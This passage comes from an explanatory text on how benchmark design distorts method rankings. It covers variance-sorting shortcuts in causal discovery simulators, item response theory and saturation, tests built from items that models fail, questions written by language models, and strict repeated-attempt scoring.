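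Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the problem starts early in the optimisation, when the first few steps favour arrows into high-variance variables. The constraint against loops would then eliminate the opposite arrows. Performance collapses whether or not this explanation is right.

Other kinds of data can expose the problem, but a second batch from the same source would not have, as with the scanner borders. One test used measurements of proteins in human cells, for which biologists have a widely used causal graph. Varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and the performance pattern from the simulations did not appear.

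The shortcut also affected the Causality 4 Climate competition at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Ordinary regression on the raw data beat purpose-built causal discovery methods because large coefficients happened to indicate causal links.

New benchmarks still need a varsortability check. In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) present a time-series generator with separate settings for features such as the graph, the noise and missing values. After questions from reviewers, they measured the generator's varsortability for links within a time step and got 0.93. The table shows each method's F1 for the arrows it reported. DYNOTEARS is the time-series version of NOTEARS.

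| Method | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A random order does well because time already fixes the direction of most arrows. Each graph has four to eight arrows, and only one to three of them link variables at the same time step. DYNOTEARS stayed ahead of the other published methods, but its lead over the best of them shrank from 0.23 to 0.05. Scores for the methods that ignore scale didn't change. So the generator had inflated DYNOTEARS's lead, but it wasn't the only reason DYNOTEARS won.

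Broad robustness tests can miss this kind of problem if they keep the same underlying simulator. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve methods on data that violated their assumptions in eight ways, such as hidden common causes, measurement error and missing values. NOTEARS and its relatives performed well in every scenario except the one that standardised the data. The linear tests started from a simulator with the usual weights of 0.5 to 2, so the variance pattern probably survived in most of the other seven scenarios, which would make good results there weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

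### Traces that survive standardising

Standardising makes the variances equal but leaves the correlations unchanged. Take a chain of four variables, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, in which every weight and every noise variance is 1. The variables have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Noise accounts for all of the variance in X₁, half in X₂, a third in X₃ and a quarter in X₄, so each later variable follows its cause more closely. The correlations between neighbours therefore rise along the chain, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87. Someone who knew only that the variables formed a chain could guess its direction from this rise, and Reisach and colleagues showed that such a rule beats chance on standardised data.

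Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, turned this observation into a second baseline. The share of a variable's variance that its causes explain tends to rise along the causal order, but nobody can compute that share without knowing the causes. They use R² instead, the share that all the other variables together explain:

R² = 1 − Var(X − X̂)/Var(X),

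where X̂ is the prediction of X from all the others. R² is an upper bound on the share that the causes explain, because a variable's effects also help to predict it.

R²-sortability uses the same formula as varsortability, with R² in place of the variance. In the four-variable chain, the R² values of X₁ to X₄ are 0.50, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.75. Of the six pairs of cause and effect, direct or indirect, four are in the right order, X₂ and X₄ tie, and X₃ and X₄ are in the wrong order. Counting the tie as half, the R²-sortability is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Standardising lowers the chain's varsortability from 1 to 0.5 but leaves its R²-sortability unchanged.

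A baseline that sorts variables by R² and then regresses could match or beat established methods on common simulated benchmarks. It remained unclear how common high R²-sortability is in real data, so a method's win may still result from how the simulator generates the data, even after the data are standardised.

### Generators built to remove the pattern

Several groups have since changed how the simulator draws weights and noise. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) compares these generators and introduces a new one, UUMC. The table shows the results on random graphs of 20 variables.

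| Generator | Main idea | Variance along the causal order | R² along the causal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual simulator | Draw weights from a fixed range | Rises | Rises |
| IPA | Rescale as if a variable's causes were independent | Falls | Falls |
| 50-50 | Make half of each variable's variance noise | No trend | Falls |
| iSCM | Standardise each variable before generating the next | No trend | Falls slightly, more in dense graphs |
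| DAG Onion | Draw a random joint distribution that fits the graph | Falls | Rises in sparse graphs, falls in dense ones |
| UUMC | Draw each variable's weights evenly, then rescale to a variance of 1 | No trend | Falls slightly |

Herman and colleagues argue that variance should not rise along the causal order in a realistic simulator, because the number of ancestors a variable has depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a chain X → Y → Z with unit weights and unit-variance noise, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. A scientist who never measured X would study the equally valid chain Y → Z, where Y still has a variance of 2. The usual simulator would give Y a variance of 1 because it comes first in that chain.

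They still expect some trace of the order to remain. A variable with many effects is easy to predict from them because their separate noise partly cancels out, while a variable with many causes is harder to predict because those causes carry no information about its own noise. They therefore expect R² to fall slightly along the causal order in data generally, so they did not remove this trend.

The choice of generator changed which method won. On the usual simulator, NOTEARS led and BOSS, which searches over possible orders of the variables, was a close second. On every other generator, NOTEARS's performance dropped far more than any other method's, and BOSS came first. BOSS's lead was much smaller on UUMC than on the other four alternatives, although iSCM has nearly the same sortability as UUMC. Herman and colleagues take this as evidence that the permitted range of weights can affect a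 comparison even when no method is exploiting a known pattern.

All of these generators still draw the same kinds of random graph, and the graph can reveal the causal order too. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable's relatives as all the descendants of its ancestors, where every variable counts as its own ancestor and descendant. In most models, these are the variables it is correlated with. An effect has all the relatives of its cause and possibly more, so the number of relatives never falls from cause to effect.

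If A and B both cause C, A and B have two relatives each and C has three, so sorting by this count correctly puts C last. In a chain A → B → C, every variable has three relatives, so the count doesn't help order them. Random graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, the range that many benchmarks use, tend to resemble the first case. Reisach and colleagues estimated each variable's relatives by counting its significant correlations, sorted the variables by that count and regressed as before. On several of the generators, this method performed almost as well as FLOP, the best method in their tests, when graphs had one or two arrows per variable. It was also still useful on iSCM, DAG Onion and UUMC data, which researchers had designed to remove the other patterns.

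The pattern in the graph varies widely between real systems. The graph for the protein data scores 0.50 and the graph of a factory assembly line scores 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 means that the order can't be predicted at all from the number of relatives and 1 means that it can be predicted perfectly. A benchmark made only of typical random graphs would represent the factory fairly well but the proteins badly.

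### FLOP against DirectLiNGAM

FLOP's success on random graphs at first seems surprising because it is designed to find only the equivalence class. It searches for the graph with the best trade-off between fit and simplicity, using only correlations. DirectLiNGAM is designed to find the full graph. It uses the fact that, when the noise is not Gaussian, regressing one variable on another leaves a remainder independent of the predictor only if the predictor is the cause. Theory therefore seems to favour DirectLiNGAM on linear data with non-Gaussian noise.

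Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, tested the two methods on such data, with 50 variables, 1,000 observations and 50 graphs per setting. When FLOP returned a class of several graphs, they picked one at random. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average of four direct causes per variable, FLOP recovered the true graph better than DirectLiNGAM. The equivalence classes of these graphs are small, so the correlations determine the direction of nearly every arrow, and the few random choices reduce accuracy less than DirectLiNGAM's estimation errors do.

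Kugler and colleagues then kept the other settings and replaced the random graphs with chains in which no variable has two causes. The ranking reversed, and DirectLiNGAM won. Any of the 50 variables could be the source of the chain, so its class contains 50 graphs. FLOP still found which variables were linked, but it had to guess the source. If the true source and the guess are each equally likely to be any variable, about 17 of the 49 arrows will point the wrong way on average. DirectLiNGAM can use the shape of the noise to find the direction of the arrows.

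More observations would not have helped FLOP on the chains, because correlations contain no information about the direction of the arrows. The random graphs left FLOP very few arrows to orient, so its result there does not show that it orients arrows better in general.

In further tests, Kugler and colleagues changed one setting at a time and included the baseline that sorts by variance.

| Change to the generator | FLOP | DirectLiNGAM | Sorting by variance |
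|---|---|---|---|
| More arrows per variable, random graphs | Gets worse | Stable | Stable |
| Noise closer to Gaussian, random graphs | Stable | Gets worse | Stable |
| Larger weights, chains | Stable | Stable | Improves |

Each change has an explanation. When a variable has many causes, the effect of each becomes faint and the graph with the best score is no longer the true one, so a more thorough search would not help FLOP. DirectLiNGAM needs noise that is clearly not Gaussian. Larger weights make the variance grow faster along a chain. A researcher could choose settings that make any of these methods look good, or might unknowingly favour one by copying the settings of an earlier paper.

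### Could the pattern be real?

Not everyone agrees that benchmarks should remove sortability. If variance rises from causes to effects in some field, a method that uses this pattern is relying on a real feature of the data, and removing it would make the benchmark less realistic. Kugler and colleagues point out that theorists already accept other assumptions that nobody can verify, such as equal noise variances, and ask why sortability should be treated differently.

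The evidence from real systems is thin and mixed. In *Sortability of Time Series Data*, Lohse and Wahl (2024) examined river flow, where water upstream affects the flow downstream, and the Causal Chamber, a physical device in which the experimenter controls what influences what. The Causal Chamber data had high varsortability and low R² values. Herman and colleagues describe the river data as being at the opposite extreme. Lohse and Wahl offer explanations for these patterns but call them hypotheses.

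Herman and colleagues conclude from these two systems that the consistent pattern in simulated data is unrealistic, while Kugler and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that sortability can be a genuine property of real data. These readings are compatible, because two systems are enough to show that high varsortability occurs outside simulators but too few to show how often.

In practice, users of a causal discovery method can't compute varsortability, because that requires the true graph, which is what they are trying to find. They could still have independent reasons to trust the scale, for example if all the variables are amounts of the same substance at successive stages of a process. Without such reasons, a method whose answer changes when the units switch from grams to kilograms seems hard to justify, even if it scores well on raw simulated data.

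Another response is to base the data generator on a real system. *causalAssembly* (Göbler, Windisch and colleagues, 2023) uses 98 measurements of each of 15,581 parts from an assembly line. Process experts supplied the causal links within each of ten manufacturing processes, and the researchers estimated the links between processes by regression. They then trained random forests on the real measurements to generate new data that fit the combined graph. This avoids arbitrary weights and noise, although the links between processes are still estimates.

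Göbler and colleagues standardised the generated data and ran well-known methods with default settings. On the full line, NOTEARS had the best structural Hamming distance and structural intervention distance, but partly because it reported very few arrows. An empty graph would have matched or beaten every method on Hamming distance. On one station of the same line, with 16 variables, DirectLiNGAM did best on most measures and NOTEARS did no better than a random order. The number of observations also differed (5,000 for the full line and 500 for the station), so the graph may not be the only reason for the change. Even so, no one method did best throughout the realistic data from this factory.

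### A generator's settings are assumptions

A simulated benchmark ranks methods for data like its own. The program that generates the data sets the range of weights, the noise, the number of arrows and the shape of the graph, and a method does well if its assumptions fit those settings. Kugler and colleagues argue that a benchmark therefore serves partly as a theory, but one whose assumptions are less explicit. For example, the requirement that the noise not be Gaussian is written into a theorem about DirectLiNGAM, while the requirement that the graphs have small equivalence classes doesn't appear on a leaderboard where FLOP comes first.

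They also conjecture that no benchmark can avoid this problem, because removing one pattern introduces another. Their example is iSCM, which removes varsortability by standardising each variable as it is generated. This confines the weights to a smaller range, in which some real links are more likely to leave almost no correlation in the data. This disadvantages methods that depend on detecting every link. The conjecture is unproven, but it is consistent with the results of attempted repairs so far. Several of the newer generators reversed a trend they were meant to remove, and all the newer generators still produce graphs that reveal the causal order.

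Some settings are still easier to defend than others. Units are often arbitrary, so an evaluator has a good reason to standardise the data, or at least to test methods with and without standardising. But whether the graphs should be dense, sparse or chain-like depends on where people will use the method. For settings like this, Kugler and colleagues recommend changing the setting gradually and reporting where each method stops beating its rivals, which is more informative than one average over a fixed mixture.

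The same reasoning applies to any benchmark whose items come from a program, including generators with a difficulty setting and language models that write test questions. Even a million random graphs would have given the wrong ranking of FLOP and DirectLiNGAM for chains.

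## Can a harder test reverse the order, and is it fair to every method?

When the best methods on a leaderboard all score above 95%, evaluators usually turn to a harder test to spread the scores out again. A change in the order only sometimes reveals which method was better all along, though evaluators often assume it always does. The harder test may require a different ability, not just more of the same one. Its developers may also have picked items because one particular model got them wrong, which handicaps that model.

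### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam boards have long used item response theory, a family of statistical models that place test-takers and questions on the same scale. In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With a = 1, someone whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of success, and someone one unit below has a 27% chance.

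Suppose model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 1. The table shows how they would do on items of three difficulties, with a = 1. The last column gives the number of items an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, using the same criterion of 2.80 standard errors as before. The calculation assumes that the two models' mistakes on items of equal difficulty are independent.

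| Difficulty | A (%) | B (%) | Gap (points) | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 2.9 | about 570 |
| 1.5 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 24.5 | about 60 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | about 1,490 |

A's ability is one unit higher than B's in every row, but the gap in accuracy ranges from 1 to 24 points. At difficulty −2 both models answer nearly every item correctly (a ceiling effect), and at difficulty 6 both miss nearly every item (a floor effect). The gap is widest when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities, so the best difficulty depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare. Two stronger models with abilities of 5 and 4 would score 97.1% and 92.4% on the items that separated A and B by 24 points.

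On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. Guessing shrinks the widest gap between A and B from 24.5 points to 18.4.

### How benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks that appear in major developers' technical reports. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. Benchmarks built by experts resisted saturation better than those built by crowd workers. Keeping the test data private did not protect against saturation.

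The result for private data makes sense, because secrecy stops developers from training on the answers but doesn't stop models from getting better at the task. If a model's ability rises from 2 to 5, its accuracy on items of difficulty 1.5 rises from 62% to 97%, whether or not the items are private. A private test set can still prevent contamination from distorting the ranking in the meantime, so the finding isn't an argument for publishing everything.

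On the leaderboard of SvelteBench, a set of programming tasks for the Svelte web framework, 39 of 286 models share first place with 100%. They include the much older Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, is listed 41st with 98.9%. Most scores differ by steps of about 1.1 points, which suggests around 90 attempts per model. If so, Astra missed first place because of a single failed attempt. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would get 90 out of 90 only about 40% of the time, so places 1 to 49 give hardly any information about which model is better.

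At the other extreme, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces a benchmark of professional work, such as chip design and finance, on which the best model scores 12%. A top score of 12% leaves more room for comparison than one of 99%. If every item had the same difficulty and a = 1, a model one unit weaker than the leader would score about 5%, and some 230 items would be enough to detect the difference. Such a test can't separate the weaker models, because they all score close to zero.

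### Difficulty alone doesn't reverse the order

In Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty, a harder test cannot reverse the order of two methods. The same is true of the formula above as long as a is positive, even when averaged over many items that differ in both difficulty and discrimination. So if one ability drives success, a harder test can shrink or widen the better model's lead in expected score but never reverse it.

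This applies to expected scores. On 100 items of difficulty 6, A would answer about 1.8 correctly on average and B about 0.7. B would score higher than A about 13% of the time and tie with it another 22% of the time, so a reversal on a very hard test is often just noise.

If the reversal is larger than chance would produce, the scores must depend on something besides a single ability. The cause may be a shortcut, as with the method that led only while more than two thirds of the items contained one. Wrong answer keys can also cause a reversal. A strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the right answer, so it is less likely to match a wrong key, and the item behaves as if a were negative. A few wrong keys make little difference on an ordinary test, but they can matter a lot on a test made up of items that strong models were marked wrong on.

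The order can also reverse when the harder items require a second ability. Suppose short programming tasks depend only on the ability to write correct code, θ₁, while long ones also depend on the ability to navigate a large program, θ₂. Model X has θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 0, and model Y has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1.5. If the chance of success on a short task is 1/(1 + exp(−θ₁)), X scores 95% and Y 73%. If the chance on a long task is 1/(1 + exp(−(0.5θ₁ + θ₂ − 2))), X scores 38% and Y 50%. The long tasks are harder for both models, but the order changes because the mixture of skills changes. If the developers had made the short tasks trickier without making the programs larger, X would have stayed ahead.

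Real models have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trails by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A new test with a larger share of programming could put Fable 5.1 first even if the test were no harder. Developers of harder coding tests often make the tasks larger as well as stricter. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models' results on the new and previous versions of its test, and SWE-2 fell from third place among them to last.

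### Setting the difficulty in a generator

When a program generates the test data, evaluators can set the difficulty instead of estimating it from the scores. Researchers in community detection have done this for more than twenty years. Their task is to divide a network, such as the friendships in a school, into groups whose members have more links with each other than with outsiders.

*Community structure in social and biological networks* (Girvan and Newman, 2002) used networks of 128 nodes in four groups of 32. Each node has 16 links on average, and the experimenter decides how many of them lead outside its group. The groups are obvious when two links lead outside, but they have vanished when twelve of the 16 do, because about three quarters of the other nodes lie outside any given group and random links would produce the same proportion. Many algorithms did almost perfectly on the easier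 networks. The networks also weren't very realistic, since in real ones a few nodes have very many links and the groups differ widely in size.

Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi (2008) designed the LFR benchmark to correct this. In the networks it generates, most nodes have few links and some have very many, and group sizes vary in a similar way. The mixing parameter, μ, sets the share of each node's links that lead outside its group. Researchers raise μ step by step and plot each algorithm's accuracy against it. When Lancichinetti and Fortunato compared twelve algorithms in 2009, these curves separated methods that had looked much alike on the four-group test. Louvain and Infomap were among the best.

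These two algorithms also show how curves can cross. Louvain looks for the division with the highest modularity,

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the groups, L is the number of links in the network, l the number inside the group, and d the total number of link ends attached to its nodes. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. Infomap instead considers a walker that follows links at random and looks for the division that allows the shortest description of its route. Dividing the network saves space because different groups can reuse the same short node names, as towns reuse street names, but every step from one group to another costs extra.

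An algorithm that maximises modularity perfectly can give the wrong answer even on a network that should be easy. One example is a ring of 30 groups of five nodes, where all the nodes in a group are linked to each other and each group has one link to the next. Only 9% of link ends lead outside a group. The true groups have a modularity of 0.876, but merging them into 15 neighbouring pairs raises it to 0.888. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this weakness in 2007 and called it the resolution limit. Infomap's criterion favours the true groups here, because they need 3.21 bits per step of the walk and the merged pairs need 3.76.

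Girvan and Newman's four groups with μ = 0.45 are a much harder test by the usual standard. Describing the walk takes about 7.20 bits per step with the true groups and 7.00 with no division, so by Infomap's criterion the network has no groups. The modularity of the true division is 0.30, compared with 0 for a single group, so Louvain still has a good chance of finding it. This reverses the order of the two algorithms, although both had been among the best in the same comparison.

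Yang, Algesheimer and Tessone (2016) found a similar contrast when they tested eight algorithms on LFR networks. As μ rose, Infomap's accuracy collapsed while Louvain's declined more gradually. A leaderboard that averaged over all values of μ would hide this difference. Difficulty also depends on more than μ, since many small groups can be a bigger problem for Louvain than a large share of outside links.

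Making the test harder also stops being useful beyond a certain point. For very large networks built like the four-group test, mathematicians have worked out that no algorithm can do better than chance once more than about 9 of every 16 links lead outside the group. Links inside the groups are still more common than random wiring would produce, but the network contains too little information to recover the groups. An evaluator who knew only that every algorithm scored near zero might wrongly conclude that the field needed better algorithms.

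ABCD, a newer generator from 2021, has a noise setting that is easier to interpret than LFR's μ. It runs from clearly separated groups at 0 to a purely random network at 1. In LFR networks, μ = 1 means that no links fall inside the groups, which is itself a pattern that an algorithm could detect.

### Items chosen because a model failed them

Benchmark developers can't directly adjust the difficulty of photographs or exam questions, so they often run an existing model on a large pool of items and keep the ones it gets wrong. This reliably produces a harder test, but it can put the model used to select the items at a disadvantage.

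Suppose models A, B and C are equally good. Each solves 80% of a pool of items, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows their scores after different kinds of selection, assuming each model gives the same answers on the final test as it did during selection.

| Items kept | Share of the pool | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Those A failed | 20% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
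| Those A or B failed | 36% | 44 | 44 | 80 |
| Those A and B both failed | 4% | 0 | 0 | 80 |

If the developers use A to select the items, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally good. If they use both A and B, the comparison between those two is fair again, but C looks far better than either. The test is no harder for C, which still solves 80% of the items. A model released a year later would be in C's position, so part of its apparent progress would come from not having existed when the developers chose the items.

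Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the distortion smaller. The ImageNet models discussed earlier were both right or both wrong on about 85% of images. If A and B each solve 80% of the items and agree that often, B solves 37.5% of the items that A failed. B therefore still has a large lead of 37.5 points on those items, even though the two models are equally accurate overall.

A language model may also fail a question by chance and get it right on the next try. If all of A's failures were of this kind, A would score 80% again on the selected items. The more consistently a model fails the same questions, the more the selection lowers its score.

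Building a hard test from the items a model fails also collects items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a strong model gets 95% of the other 980 right. It fails 49 of those, and the wrong keys can add as many as 20 apparent failures. The share of items with wrong keys could therefore rise from 2% in the pool to as much as 29% in the "hard" test. Selecting items with an even better model would raise this share further.

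Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested these concerns in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted a filtering method called AFLite, which removes the items that simple classifiers can solve using a chosen model's internal representation of the text, and applied it with 18 models in turn. Stronger models produced harder test sets, as intended, but the ranking on the filtered sets was unstable and depended heavily on which model was used for filtering. The filtered sets also contained more items whose labels human annotators disagreed about, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed answers. In smaller experiments on two datasets of questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's performance suffered more than the others'.

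Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) applied the selection to training data in *A Challenging Benchmark for Low-Resource Learning*. They trained a classifier for one pass through a large dataset, then used the examples on which it did worst as a small training set for other models. For their eight language datasets, the classifier was BERT, a widely used pretrained model. Pretrained models usually have a clear advantage when training data is scarce, but on these sets the advantage disappeared. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a weakness that ordinary benchmarks had missed. They may be right, but the result could also come from using BERT to choose the examples, because models pretrained in a similar way probably find similar examples misleading. Repeating the selection with a model that had no pretraining would help to tell these explanations apart.

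Some of the best-known recent tests use selection by failure (the last row of the table). One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many academic subjects. Its developers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The very low scores of the first models tested were partly due to this rule, so they are a poor baseline for measuring later models' improvement.

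### Choosing hard topics instead of hard items

The distortion from chance failures disappears if developers use one set of items to find out what is hard and a different set for the test. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that makes this possible because it looks for difficult topics rather than individual items. In one task, translation from English into four languages, a language model first divides broad subjects into about 3,200 narrow topics. The search then repeatedly picks a topic, collects a text about it from the web, has several systems translate the text and scores the results. Sometimes it tries a new topic; otherwise it returns to the hardest one found so far, up to a limit. It came close to finding the ten hardest topics with about 6% of the resources needed to test everything.

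The hardest topics were difficult to predict. The difference between prison and jail ranked first, with a difficulty score of 39.5, while the hardest section of the established translation tests that Xu and colleagues examined scored 17.3. Legal terms for property were also difficult. The researchers note that people might expect Baroque music theory to be harder for a model than concrete masonry, but the reverse can be true.

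They also checked whether the same topics were hard for different systems. The table shows where each system's ten hardest topics rank, on average, in the other systems' lists. On a system's own list, the average is 5.5 by definition.

| Ten hardest topics for | Place for Gemini | Place for Gemma | Place for Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.5 | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma | 48.4 | 5.5 | 47.3 |
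| Google Translate | 16.8 | 20.9 | 5.5 |

Even an average rank of 48 is within the hardest 2% of the topics, so most of the difficulty is shared. This is close to what item response theory assumes, and it suggests that a test made from these topics would be reasonably fair to the three systems. But all three come from Google, so the result may not hold for models from other developers. The agreement was also weaker between languages, as the ten hardest topics for German ranked 345th on average for Chinese.

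Xu and colleagues argue that harder texts help to compare models as well as expose their failures. The table of abilities and difficulties supports this for models near the ceiling, where raising the difficulty from −2 to 1.5 reduced the number of items needed from about 570 to 60. But the argument depends on a fair measure of difficulty. Their translation scores came from a Gemini model. They checked these with MetricX, a separate scoring program, which also showed the selected texts getting harder as the search went on. In a second task, factual questions, they estimated difficulty only from the errors of three versions of Gemini. A ranking on those topics could therefore be unfair to Gemini if its knowledge gaps differ from those of its rivals.

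### Language models as question writers

Having a language model write the questions is cheaper still, but models are poor judges of how hard their questions will be. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, asked GPT-4o mini to write multiple-choice questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10, then measured each question's actual difficulty by how often a panel of other models got it wrong. For questions in the style of the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the Spearman correlation between requested and actual difficulty was 0.021, or practically none. Asking the model to rate the difficulty of the finished questions raised the correlation only to 0.089.

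Yuan and colleagues estimated difficulty better with a more indirect method. They had the model answer each question several times and counted how often its answer differed from the key. This count had a correlation of 0.415 with the actual difficulty. Their system, BenchMaker, gives the model the hardest questions by this measure as examples and asks it to write harder ones. But a question with a wrong key would also get a high score, so the system needs separate checks on the answers. In one check, the model compares the reasoning behind the key with the reasoning behind its own most common answer and chooses between them.

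The scores of 12 models on BenchMaker's questions had a correlation of 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro. This is impressive for questions that cost half a cent each, but it is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, not whether the models rank in the same order. If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, they would still typically deviate from the line by almost 4 points. Models with similar scores could then easily change places, though models of very different quality would keep their order.

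*STRESSEVAL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines selection by failure with automatic writing. The researchers collected questions about texts, tables and databases that GPT-5.2 had answered wrongly, then had GPT-5.2 analyse each failure and write new questions that pose the same difficulty. In one example, a model has to decide which of two subscriptions is cheaper per month, but the table lists one price per month and the other per year. The analysis records the step that went wrong (converting to the same unit) and the feature that triggered the error (the mixed billing periods). GPT-5.2 then creates a new table with the same trap, using fictional names so that a model can't answer from memory. Two automatic reviewers check that the question has a clear answer and contains the intended difficulty.

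Other failures came from a missing fact. For these, the new questions keep the original source text and combine the missing fact with another that the text contains. A model that doesn't know the maximum bandwidth of Wi-Fi 7, for example, will also fail any question that builds on that number. Several questions may therefore depend on the same fact, and a model that happens to know it can gain on all of them. The standard error has to account for this, as with DROP's questions about shared passages.

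Several leading models' accuracy dropped much more on the new questions than on the original benchmarks. The ranking is harder to interpret because GPT-5.2 had two roles in making the test. Choosing questions it failed should lower its score, but having it write the questions and answers might raise it, since a model may find its own phrasing and its own idea of a correct answer easier to match. These effects could cancel out, but a single set of questions isn't enough to tell.

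Using a second writer would separate the difference in ability from the advantage of writing the test. Suppose models G and H each write a test by the same procedure. On G's test, G scores 60% and H 58%. On H's test, G scores 55% and H 61%. G leads by 2 points on its own test and trails by 6 on the other. On average, H leads by 2 points, and each test shifts the gap by 4 points in favour of the model that wrote it. Readers who saw only G's test would have the order backwards.

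### Easy questions with a strict rule

Test developers can also lower scores near the ceiling without using harder questions, by requiring a model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

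The strict rule spread out scores that had been almost equal. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. Under the strict rule, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the top twelve scored 99.3% to 100% when one success was enough, so that measure could hardly rank them.

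In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) lists single-try scores of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. These models also took the top three places, in the same order, under the strict rule. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

The order could have changed, because passing under the strict rule depends on consistency as well as accuracy. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of getting any question wrong. It scores 98% on a single try but answers all 16 questions correctly in only 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the families. A second model answers every question correctly in 95% of the families and every question wrong in the rest. It scores 95% by either measure, so it ranks below the first model on a single try but well above it under the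 strict rule. Astra is closer to the second model. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have passed about 70% of the families instead of 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a limited number of families.

The strict scores are also less certain than 544 questions might suggest, because there are only 136 families. A model that passes 85% of the families has a standard error of about 3 points. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the published intervals come from resampling whole families, which correctly treats the four variants as related. Astra leads Carbon by almost 12 points, but models only 2 or 3 points apart could easily change places on another set of families.

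Humanity's First Exam also selects questions by failure, though in a milder form. An original question qualified if any of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) made a mistake in four attempts each, or 20 attempts in all. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of failing, 64% of such questions would still qualify, so the rule lets in many that every model usually gets right. At least three of four human raters also had to answer each question correctly, which should have removed most questions with wrong answer keys. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores.

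The rule is fairer than selecting against a single model, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had at least one model on the panel. But Google and Anthropic had two each and OpenAI had one, so Google and Anthropic models had more chances to add questions to the test by failing them. If newer models inherit some of their predecessors' specific weaknesses, this would slightly favour OpenAI, whose models came first and second. The size of this effect is unknown and may well be negligible. Kelly and colleagues could estimate it by ranking the models again on only the questions GPT-5.5 failed, then on only those a Claude or Gemini model failed.

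The mix of questions probably matters more. Images appear in 79 of the 136 families, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers, especially errors in judging position or direction and in counting objects. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with text. The ranking of the top models therefore largely reflects how reliably they process images, and a company that needs a model only for text would learn more from the results on the other 57 families.

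## Why do detectors of AI-generated images and video change places on new material?

Detectors of AI-generated images and video constantly face material unlike their training data, because companies release new generators every few months and people crop, compress and edit the results before posting them. Open-source detectors did much worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that circulated online in 2024, than on older benchmarks. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) compared published detectors on GenImage, the benchmark with the compression shortcut, and on Chameleon, a set of realistic pictures from AI-art websites. UnivFD, a widely used detector, was 88.8% accurate on GenImage but 57.2% accurate on Chameleon, where it recognised only 3% of the generated pictures.

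A drop like this doesn't show whether the best detector on the old benchmark is still the best on the new one. Two benchmarks from 2026, one for video and one for images, let readers compare the rankings.

### Fake footage that continues a real frame

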